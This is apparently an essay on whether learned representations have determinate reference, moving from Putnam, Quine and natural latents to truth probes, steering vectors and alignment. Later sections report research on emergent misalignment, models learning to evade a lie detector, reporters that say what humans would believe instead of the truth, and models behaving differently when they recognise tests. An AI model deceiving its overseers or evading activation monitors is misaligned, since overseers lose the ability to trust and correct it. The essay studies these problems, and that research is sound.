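A coordinate can have fixed relations to the network's other coordinates. It can also covary reliably with something in the world, as the mercury in a thermometer does with temperature. Reference requires more than this, because a representation that refers to something can be mistaken about it. When a thermometer is next to a stove, the mercury still covaries with the temperature of the air around it, and the reading is wrong only because somebody is using it to measure the temperature of the room.

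An identifiability theorem can show that a learned coordinate has a fixed place in a structure. The proof assumes that true latent variables z₁, …, zₙ generated the data and concludes that each learned coordinate is a function of one of them, such as h(z₁). The researcher adds that z₁ is the size of the animal, but the proof doesn't use this. The theorem establishes that the coordinate covaries with whatever z₁ really was only if real photographs were generated in the assumed way.

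Under the exact theorems, the coordinate also can never misrepresent z₁, because it always equals h(z₁). Theorems for noisy data allow wrong estimates, but "wrong" there means far from z₁, which the researcher chose as the standard.

### Why structure does not settle reference

Putnam (1981), in *Reason, truth and history*, imagines an ant that crawls across sand and happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, so similarity isn't enough for reference. Similarity isn't necessary either, since the printed words "Winston Churchill" refer to the man without looking like him.

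The mathematician Max Newman had made a more formal objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that science tells us only about the structure of the unobserved world. Newman replied, and Russell accepted, that knowing only the structure would tell us almost nothing. Suppose a network arranges four internal states in order, and someone infers that four things in the world stand in a relation with the same structure. Any four things, such as a cow, a camel, a dune and the sun, stand in such a relation, because we can list them in some order and call the list a relation. The inference therefore shows only that the world contains at least four things.

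The same applies to the world map that Park's seven-task model learned. If Park had used 5,075 pebbles laid out in the same pattern as the cities, the training data would have been the same, given suitable units. The map represents cities only because Park's coordinates came from cities. More geometric questions might have improved the map, but they couldn't have distinguished cities from pebbles.

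Newman's objection no longer applies once the relation is specified, for example as distance in kilometres between particular cities. More environments help only if they bring in such a relation. If fertilising a field changes the representation, that causal connection is more than an arbitrary list of pairs.

Putnam's permutation argument shows that even a complete set of true sentences doesn't determine what its words refer to. Given a full description of a farm, we can let every word refer to something else, provided we change the relations to match. If "cow" now refers to the grass and "grass" to the camel, then "stands on" must relate the grass to the camel wherever it used to relate the cow to the grass. Every sentence keeps its truth value because the changed relations compensate for the changed referents, much as the mixing function compensates in the rotation problem.

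Putnam also built an example that works in all possible circumstances, using the invented words "cat\*" and "mat\*":

| Circumstances | "Cat\*" refers to | "Mat\*" refers to |
|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | Cherries | Trees |
| A cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | Cats | Mats |
| No cat is on a mat | Cherries | Quarks |

"A cat\* is on a mat\*" is true exactly when a cat is on a mat. In the last row, for instance, the starred sentence is false because no cherry is on a quark, and the ordinary sentence is false too. Adding more environments can't settle which meaning is correct, since the two sentences have the same truth value in every environment that anyone could include.

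Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) gives a less artificial case. A linguist studying an unknown language finds that speakers say yes to "Gavagai?" whenever a rabbit is present. The word might refer to rabbits, brief stages in a rabbit's life, attached parts of rabbits, the single scattered object made up of all rabbits, or the property of being a rabbit. Pointing doesn't settle which, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage and a rabbit part.

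The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first have to translate "same". If "gavagai" means "rabbit part", the word that seemed to mean "same" might mean "part of the same animal as", and the speaker's answers would fit either translation. Williams (2008, *Gavagai again*) describes this as the basis of Quine's argument that there is no fact of the matter about reference.

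More environments rule out some translations. If the first hundred rabbits are white, "gavagai" could mean "white animal", and a single brown rabbit might settle the question. But no environment contains a rabbit without rabbit parts. Varied data can separate two concepts only if one is sometimes present without the other in training. According to Quine, a linguist who decides on "rabbit" assumes that the speakers are enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. This assumption is an inductive bias, and a second linguist who shared it would reach the same translation whether or not it was right.

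Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem is about how a representation can be wrong. Suppose a network has a state that becomes active for cows and also for horses on dark nights. We would like to say that the state means "cow" and that the horses are mistakes. But if horses cause 3% of the activations, "cow" fits 97% of them and "cow or horse on a dark night" fits them all. If covariation fixed the meaning, the state would mean the disjunction and would never be wrong. Landau and Keren (2026) review this problem and a related one in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. The related problem is that the causal chain from an animal to the state has many links, such as the pattern of reflected light, and the state might represent any of them.

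Training on more environments helps up to a point. With enough labelled pictures of horses at night, the network would probably learn to tell them from cows, and the state would stop responding to the horses. But this removes the error without explaining why it was an error. It was one because somebody decided that "cow" was the wrong label for a horse. If the state still responds to bison in fog, we again have to explain why it means "cow" and not "cow or bison in fog".

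### What might fix the reference

David Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), replied that the world makes some interpretations better than others. Some properties are natural, meaning that the things that have them really are alike, and words refer to natural properties where possible. "Cat\*" is a poor candidate because it groups cats in some circumstances with cherries in others. Lewis thought that physics discovers the most natural properties, and that other properties are natural to the extent that they can be defined fairly briefly in terms of those.

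Putnam had anticipated replies of this kind. He argued that if someone adds that words must refer to natural properties, we can reinterpret "natural" too. Lewis answered that the interpretation itself has to assign natural properties to words, whatever anyone says about them. It isn't enough for an interpretation to make the added sentence true.

This answer seems right to many philosophers, but it is of limited help with neural networks. Naturalness could favour "size" over "size plus brightness" as the meaning of a coordinate that fits both equally well. But if training has produced only blends, naturalness can't give the network a coordinate for size. It also helps less with concepts such as justice, which would presumably need a very long definition in terms of physics.

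Causal theories add a connection with particular things. Lewis suggested that the description "the causal source of my uses of 'beech tree'" might help fix the reference of "beech tree". Such a theory can distinguish cities from pebbles in Park's experiment, because the training data came from the coordinates of cities. But the causes of a cow photograph include light, a camera and a photographer as well as a cow, so the theory must also specify which link in the causal chain determines the reference.

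Functional theories explain what a state represents by what the state is for. Landau and Keren discuss one version, teleosemantics, which they associate with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske. On this view, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that function comes from the history that made the state useful. If evolution or training preserved a state because it helped a system respond to cows, a response to a horse is a mistake even if it happens often.

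Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment is the classic difficulty for this view. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact physical copy of a person. The copy behaves normally but has no evolutionary history, so its states would seem to represent nothing. For AI, we could imagine two networks with identical weights, one trained and the other assembled by chance. As Landau and Keren explain, Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it through learning and successful interaction with the world.

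A trained network has a history of this kind, so its states can have functions. But the training objective may not determine which of the interpretations we care about is right. If people labelled the photographs, training rewarded the network for predicting their labels, and a state that tracks "what people call a cow" would help with that at least as much as one that tracks cows. The two differ only where people make mistakes, and in those cases training rewards the network for reproducing the mistake. The same ambiguity, between what is true and what people believe, makes honest reporting hard to train. For a language model, the function may have even less to do with cows, since pretraining rewards only the prediction of text.

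Landau and Keren apply these arguments to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which can be read modestly, as claiming that models are converging on a shared statistical model of their data, or more strongly, as claiming that they are recovering the structure of reality. Huh and colleagues connect their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually approach the truth. Putnam, in *Realism and Reason*, had similarly described realism as an empirical theory that explains why scientific theories tend to converge. Landau and Keren object that similarity scores only measure how similarly models organise their inputs, and can't show why a state represents one thing and not another, or which of its responses are errors.

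They want researchers to identify the parts of a network that carry content, trace how later parts use them, and explain how they contribute to success and failure at particular tasks. This programme is reasonable, and some interpretability research already resembles it. They are less convincing when they treat Gröger and colleagues' finding that wide models look similar by chance as a practical consequence of the disjunction problem. A shuffling test can correct for chance similarity, but the disjunction problem would remain even if two models matched perfectly.

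### Natural latents

Proponents of the natural abstraction hypothesis agree with Lewis that the world favours some concepts over others, but they try to derive the favoured concepts from probability theory. They claim that small summaries contain nearly all the information about a system that matters far away from it. For example, the rotation of a gear affects the rest of the machine, while the jiggling of its individual atoms does not. They also claim that many kinds of learner, including people and AI systems, draw their concepts from the same roughly discrete set of summaries. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but could learn it from a few examples.

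Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when one agent can translate its variables into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables to explain them. Two conditions matter:

- A variable satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. It then accounts for everything that the two parts have in common.
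- A variable satisfies redundancy if X₁ alone is enough to determine it, and so is X₂ alone.

A variable that satisfies both is a natural latent, such as the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can determine the temperature from any sizeable region, and once we know it, the details of one region don't help us predict those of a distant one.

Suppose a cow is equally likely to be large or small, and two farmhands each judge its size five times. Each judgement is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. X₁ is the first farmhand's list of judgements, X₂ is the second's, and Alice's variable is the cow's true size. Mediation holds exactly, because the lists are independent once the size is known. Redundancy holds approximately, because seeing either list reduces Alice's uncertainty about the size from one bit to an average of 0.043 bits.

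Bob may not think in terms of large and small at all. Bob's variable might be the cow's breed and age, or something much stranger, as long as it satisfies mediation. The theorem then limits how uncertain Alice's variable can be for someone who knows Bob's:

H(Alice's variable | Bob's variable) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

H is the average remaining uncertainty, ε_med is the mediation error for Bob's variable, and ε_red is the redundancy error for Alice's. Here the limit is 0 + 2 × 0.043, or about 0.09 bits, so Bob's variable almost determines the cow's size. If each farmhand made only one judgement, the limit would be 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing.

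In the exact case, if both lists reveal the cow's size, they share that information. But once we know Bob's variable, the lists share no further information, so Bob's variable must already contain the size.

Redundancy is also necessary if Alice wants a guarantee that covers every variable Bob might use. Bob could use either farmhand's list as the latent variable, since the two lists are independent once either one is known. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each list alone.

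The guarantee is only that Bob can recover Alice's variable. Alice can't necessarily recover Bob's, which might also contain the cow's age, its breed and the weather. If both agents use natural latents, each variable determines the other.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The first result can be predicted from the second batch to within 0.058 bits on average, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. The theorem therefore implies that the coin's bias determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell have Carol record the more common side because two batches will agree on it far more often than on an exact estimate of the bias.

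A natural latent need not exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be inferred with certainty from either part of the world and that accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate. Their bounds allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but the theorem can fail when the agents' predictions differ slightly, as those of trained models always do.

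The theorem doesn't solve Quine's problem, either. A rabbit is present exactly when a rabbit stage is, so the variables "rabbit present" and "rabbit stage present" contain the same information, and the theorem treats them as one variable. Perhaps that is enough for predicting what happens next, but it leaves open what the variable refers to.

The theorem also doesn't determine how to divide a natural latent into separate variables. Suppose each half of a photograph reveals whether there is a cow and whether there is grass. If cows and grass always occur together in the training data, "cow" and "grass" are both natural latents, because they are the same variable in that data. Adding environments with cows on sand separates them. The natural latent is then the pair, which someone could equally well record as "whether there is a cow" and "whether cow and grass are both present or both absent".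 Singling out "cow" also requires the agents to compare parts of the world that have only the cow in common.

### Whether the abstractions are natural

In their survey, Chan, Lang and Jenner found several gaps in the theory, including that a measure of information ignores how hard the information is to use. For example, a one-way permutation scrambles a message by a rule that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, so by this measure two agents could have the same concept even though one could not in practice work out the other's. The later theorem about natural latents has the same limitation, because it shows that a translation exists but not that anyone could compute it.

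The definitions also depend on how we divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always close together, either both near +1 or both near −1. We can tell which location they are near from either particle's position, so this information is redundant. Physicists also describe such a system by the particles' midpoint and the distance between them. In that description, only the midpoint gives us this information, so it is no longer redundant.

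Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe strongly favours some divisions, because nothing in an agent's experience would mix the states of several distant patches of space. One of the survey's authors was not persuaded, because describing many particles by their centre of mass seems reasonable. In the natural-latents theorem, Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on X₁ and X₂. The agents therefore need to share some concepts, such as "the left half of the photograph", before the theorem can show that they share any others.

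The survey also criticized the early theorems for concerning infinite distances, at which even the gear's rotation would be lost in noise, and the lack of a major experiment after more than three years of work. The error bounds for natural latents partly answer the first criticism. Wentworth acknowledged that finite cases had proved harder than expected.

Some useful concepts don't fit the definition easily. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on the floor, there are three objects, but you can't tell that from any one of them. People with similar brains can also divide up the same situation differently. Traditional Pacific navigators tracked a voyage by picturing a third island and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes entirely imaginary.

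A broader objection is that models may converge because of what people measure, rather than because nature has only one good set of concepts. Cameras and microphones record the light and sound that people can see and hear. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would make the data more varied, but people also designed the instruments that produce these data, guided by their own theories and interests. Physics also gives some reason to doubt that concepts from every scale would merge into a single set. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and the mathematical limits that connect these theories are often not smooth.

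Critics raise this objection even against temperature, the standard example of a natural latent. They point out that a gas of molecules and a gas of photons both have a temperature, although they are made of different things. This objection seems weak, because the theorem requires only that different regions of one gas give the same value. They also argue that a gas's entropy depends on how someone groups its possible microscopic states. This is more serious, because it suggests that the favoured summaries of a system may depend on a choice that the physics doesn't determine.

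Even if these objections are correct, models trained on human data could converge on many human concepts. But that convergence would then depend on the data, and it might not continue in systems that learned mainly from experiments and measurements that no person chose.

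## What determinate concepts would do for alignment

The last premise of the optimistic argument is that a model whose concepts match human ones is easier to align. At least three tasks could become easier. The first is reading a concept from a model's activations, for example to detect when the model produces statements that it represents as false. The second is reusing a good probe or steering vector from one model in the next. The third is targeting the concept itself in training, by rewarding a model for honesty instead of for whatever a human rater approves.

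Reading a concept from a single model requires the least determinacy, since anyone with labelled examples can train a linear probe whichever axes the model uses. Reusing the concept in a second model requires a known map between the two models. Using a concept as a training target requires the most determinacy, because the representation has to keep its meaning while training changes the weights.

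### Reading a concept and changing it

Even within one model, the best vector for detecting a concept is often not the best one for changing it. Suppose true statements average 1 higher than false ones on a model's first coordinate and the same on its second, while the topic of the text pushes both coordinates up or down together. If each coordinate has variance 1 within each class, with a correlation of 0.8, the best linear probe has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate cancels much of the noise from the topic. With Gaussian noise, this probe ranks a true statement above a false one 88% of the time, compared with 76% for a probe that uses only the first coordinate. But true and false statements differ on average only along (1, 0), so steering along (1, −0.8) would also change the second coordinate, which is unrelated to truth.

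In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) looked for this gap in the language models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness and for sentiment, they built a series of vectors running from a noise-cancelling probe to the mean difference, which is the average activation for one class minus the average for the other. They compared the vectors at steering strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

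In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering vector was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The best probes ranked pairs correctly 96 to 98% of the time. The best probes for sentiment also steered about as well as the mean difference, but those for truthfulness pushed the model towards true answers only 21 to 64% as strongly. A team with an excellent truth probe may therefore still not know how to make the model more truthful.

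### Carrying a vector to another model

Roeder and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map connects the last layers of two models with identical predictions. If researchers can estimate this map from texts that both models have processed, they could reuse one model's steering vectors and probes on the other without knowing which axes are the right ones. To steer model B with a vector from model A, they would convert the vector into B's coordinates. To use A's probe on B, they would convert B's activations into A's coordinates and apply the probe there.

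Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps of this kind between their three models, using 12,800 neutral texts with no labels for truth or sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences had 44 to 93% of the effect of the target model's own mean differences and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons.

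The percentages slightly overstate how well the probes transferred, because the target models' own probes scored close to perfect. On a scale without that ceiling, the transferred probes kept 65 to 79% and still did better than steering in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Nine comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance. The maps also fitted the texts about truth and sentiment less well than neutral text, so some of the loss may come from the maps rather than from real differences between the models.

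Three models from different companies evidently store truthfulness and sentiment in ways that a linear map can partly match.

Other transfers succeed between more closely related models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly had similar effects in the 8-billion version. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) likewise maps steering vectors from smaller models to larger ones. Models in one family tend to share data and design, so these results can't show that varied data alone fixed the concepts.

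*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a stricter test that allows only a rotation between models. The researchers fitted the rotation on one set of words, then used it to transfer steering vectors for other words to a second model. They conclude that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, which is closer agreement than Roeder and colleagues' theorem guarantees. But each of these steering vectors makes a model favour one word, which is much simpler than a vector for honesty.

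### Fine-tuned models that misbehave in similar ways

Fine-tuning is a short round of further training, usually on a narrow dataset. Sometimes a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one field, such as bad medical advice, also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If every such model used the same internal direction, one monitor might catch them all.

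*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three separate fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The researchers ranked the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, by their contribution to the misbehaviour. Three of the top five heads were the same in every fine-tune. The model has several hundred heads, so this overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Activations from those heads in one fine-tune could also partly replace the corresponding activations in another.

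*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models. In one model, removing a single direction at every layer cut the rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing it only from what fine-tuning had added cut the rate to 13%. This suggests that the fine-tuning mostly triggers the direction indirectly, through the original model's layers.

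The review also notes that all these fine-tunes started from the same released model and differ only in their fine-tuning data and methods. The shared direction is therefore useful to a company that fine-tunes one model many times, but it is not evidence that two separately pretrained models would share it.

### Looking for truth without labels

A reliable reading of what a model represents as true would be especially valuable on questions that people can't check. Nobody can label those questions, so Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a search that needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They paired each question with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no", and trained a probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. The probe minimises

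[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term discourages the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to have this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can have zero loss. Let h be 1 if a question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The probabilities sum to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. By this criterion, a probe for whether the number of letters is even is as good as a perfect probe for truth. A second theorem shows that any probe can be altered to give arbitrary answers without changing a slightly corrected version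 of the loss.

The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can recover the number of letters only if the activations contain it in a suitable form. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which probes training finds in practice. They used prompts that asked whether a film review was positive, and added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each. In the language model Chinchilla, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the probes had instead learned to tell "banana" from "shed" perfectly, and which feature a probe learned depended on its random starting weights.

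They then replaced the random words with a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. This result is more worrying because ordinary text is full of opinions. A model has to track what people believe to predict what they write, and a person's beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

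### Truth probes and the variety of their data

Labels from a single dataset rule out many of these false solutions but leave many others. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone. It was 82% accurate on that dataset but only 54% on eight others, where guessing would give 50%. When they trained probes on 41 datasets, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task rose to about 70%. Asking the model whether the answers were correct gave 65%.

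Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The probe improved with more kinds of data but hardly at all with more examples of each kind, which is a small practical case of sufficient variability. The best accuracy in another model, Mistral-7B, was 77%. These probes are still far too inaccurate to use as lie detectors, although part of the error may come from questions whose answers the models don't know.

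*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found less agreement between tasks. Its probes learned different directions for different tasks and transferred poorly. Results also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements in layers 4 to 10 classified similar statements almost perfectly but misclassified nearly all the negated versions. Probes from the middle layers classified both well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

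*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that both sets of findings can be right, because a model may contain general truth directions alongside ones that work only in a particular field. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional, worked well on the others. But they scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, on two kinds of lying. In one, the model abandoned its own answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers counted true statements as lies.

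A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training had failed to find it. But the labels for the "pretend" prompts are based on what the user expects, not on the facts. A probe that gets both these and the ordinary labels right must be detecting something closer to "what this situation calls for" than to literal truth. Adding the "pretend" prompts did narrow down the concept, but the people who wrote the labels determined which concept the probe learned.

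Later training can also change how a model represents a concept. A probe trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 at detecting answers that gave in to the user in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, which had only been pretrained, and 0.62 in the chat version. So even if broad pretraining determined how a model represents honesty, developers would have to check the representation again after each later stage of training.

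### Steering vectors from varied changes

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies an identifiability theorem directly to steering vectors. The method starts from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways. For example, descriptions of a pretty, pink, matte picture frame and an ugly, grey, metallic one differ in appeal, colour and texture, but both frames may be round. If the model stores concepts linearly, the difference between its activations for the two texts is a sum of vectors, one for each concept that changed. The autoencoder reconstructs these differences using as few vectors as possible.

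They prove that this recovers the true vectors, apart from order and scale, if the concepts changed vary across pairs of texts in the same way that the features used vary across the sparse tasks of Lachapelle and colleagues. The size of the changes must also vary continuously, which may not hold for a yes-or-no concept such as truth.

The table gives the average correlation between the learned features and the concept labels in the language model Gemma-2-2B.

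| Data | Joshi and colleagues | Existing sparse autoencoder | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs with correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Agreeing with the user | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusing requests | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

Joshi and colleagues' method has a large advantage on word pairs that the researchers built to vary in known ways, but a small one on the concepts that matter for safety. They say they aim to clarify when steering vectors are identifiable, and they don't claim that their method is better in general. Someone still has to try out each vector and decide which concept it changes.

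### What is true and what a person would believe

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe a harder problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a camera films the room. The system predicts events well enough to detect when a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Its owners train a "reporter", a component that reads the system's internal activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They supply the correct answers by watching the film.

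One possible reporter translates the system's internal representation of what happened. Another predicts what a person watching the film would believe and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answer wherever the person is right. Suppose the owners label 10,000 cases, and in 100 of them a thief has made the film misleading and fooled the person. The truthful reporter's answers differ from the labels in those 100 cases, while the other reporter's answers match every label. Training on these labels therefore favours the reporter that predicts the person's belief over the truthful one.

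Adding environments doesn't necessarily help. Films of other vaults, jewels and times of day would make the data more varied without separating the truth from what a viewer would believe. The useful additions are cases where the film is misleading and the labeller knows it, perhaps because the owners staged the theft. Those cases rule out a reporter that predicts what an ordinary viewer would believe, but not one that predicts what the better-informed labeller would believe. That reporter would still differ from a truthful one whenever a theft fooled the labeller too.

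Determinate concepts don't remove this difficulty. The system might have one coordinate for "the diamond is there" and another for "a person would think the diamond is there", and every training run might reproduce both. The reporter could still learn to read either. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising a reporter's complexity and computing time, which might favour a truthful reporter, but they described cases where these penalties would fail.

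### The same concepts with different goals

A similar choice arises when a system acts. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it and continued skilfully to the end of the level.

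The training levels differed in layout, obstacles and enemies, but the goals "get the coin" and "get to the end" always required the same actions. Agents ignored the coin much less often when it was placed randomly in even a few per cent of the training levels. A small amount of the right kind of variety can therefore help a lot, as long as someone has thought of the feature that needs to vary.

The experiment doesn't show whether the agents had a concept of the coin, but having one wouldn't have guaranteed that they would pursue it. Suppose a network has one coordinate for the direction of the coin and another for the direction of the exit, both exactly right. Its final layer can follow either one and earn the same reward in every training level, so two agents with the same representation can have different goals.

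Behaviour in several environments can sometimes reveal which goal an agent has. Suppose an agent at a fork goes right with log-odds equal to the difference in reward between right and left. Let R be the reward for going right and C the reward for getting the coin. With the coin on the right, the agent goes right 88% of the time, so R + C = 2. This fits an agent that cares only about the coin, one that cares only about going right, and any mixture of the two. With the coin on the left, it goes right 27% of the time, so R − C = −1. The only solution to both equations is R = 0.5 and C = 1.5.

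Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch prove a general version in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They study agents that choose better actions more often, according to a known formula, and that care about later rewards. If π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, then the rewards

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

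explain its behaviour for any choice of the numbers V(s). Here P gives the probability of each next state s′, the sum runs over those states, and γ is the weight on the future. One environment therefore leaves one free number for every state. A second environment, with different transition probabilities, gives a second equation for the same rewards. With n states there are now 2n unknown numbers, and if the environments differ enough to supply 2n − 1 independent equations, only a constant added to every reward remains undetermined.

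The result depends on knowing how the agent turns rewards into choices. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann point out in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that an agent that maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that minimises its negative. This holds in every environment, so adding more can't distinguish the two. Models also often recognise tests, so they can behave differently in deployment.

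Developers could reward a concept inside the model directly to try to avoid inferring goals. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave tried something close to this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), using a lie detector that reads a model's activations to influence which answers training rewarded. Some models became honest. Others learned to deceive without triggering the detector, and in some settings did so in more than 85% of cases. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught more of the lies, or when a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. A well-defined concept of honesty would presumably help people build a better detector, but the reward would still depend on the detector's output, and training can change the activations it reads.

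### What optimists and sceptics can still say

An optimist can accept all this and still think determinate concepts would greatly reduce the remaining work. Suppose a model has 131,072 separate features and one of them stands for truth. If each labelled statement rules out half of the remaining candidates, 17 statements are enough to find it. If truth could instead be any blend of thousands of coordinates, there would be a continuous range of candidates to exclude. With determinate concepts, developers could also inspect an agent's features to see whether its choices depend on the one for the coin or the one for the exit, even if they hadn't thought to test the agent with the coin moved. They could then apply what they learned to the next model.

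A sceptic would reply that no available label can rule out the most dangerous candidate meanings. If "true" and "what the labeller would believe" agree on every statement that anyone can check, labelling more of those statements won't distinguish them. A capable model needs accurate concepts of both human approval and human welfare, and better training data would sharpen both. Determinate concepts would then make it easier to describe the wrong goal precisely, without making the right one more likely.

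The sceptic's point seems stronger where people can't check the answers, and the optimist's where they can, as in many practical problems. Sadeghi and Becker, for instance, steered three models towards saying "I don't know" on factual questions. This was useful, but it did little about confident errors. The share of wrong answers that turned into "I don't know" rose by 18 to 44 percentage points among those the models gave inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points among those they repeated consistently.

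Leading interpretability teams have moved towards tools that don't depend on a complete and unique list of concepts. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why a Google DeepMind team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to methods it can test on current safety problems. In one of its examples, from Anthropic, simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

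Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so overseers learn less from reading their output and need to inspect their activations more.

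*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one module to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Nobody has to decide in advance which directions are the real concepts. But good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description is true, since a false description that reliably accompanies an activation could help the second module just as much. Lindsey writes that evaluating, improving and deploying methods for monitoring activations has become more urgent.
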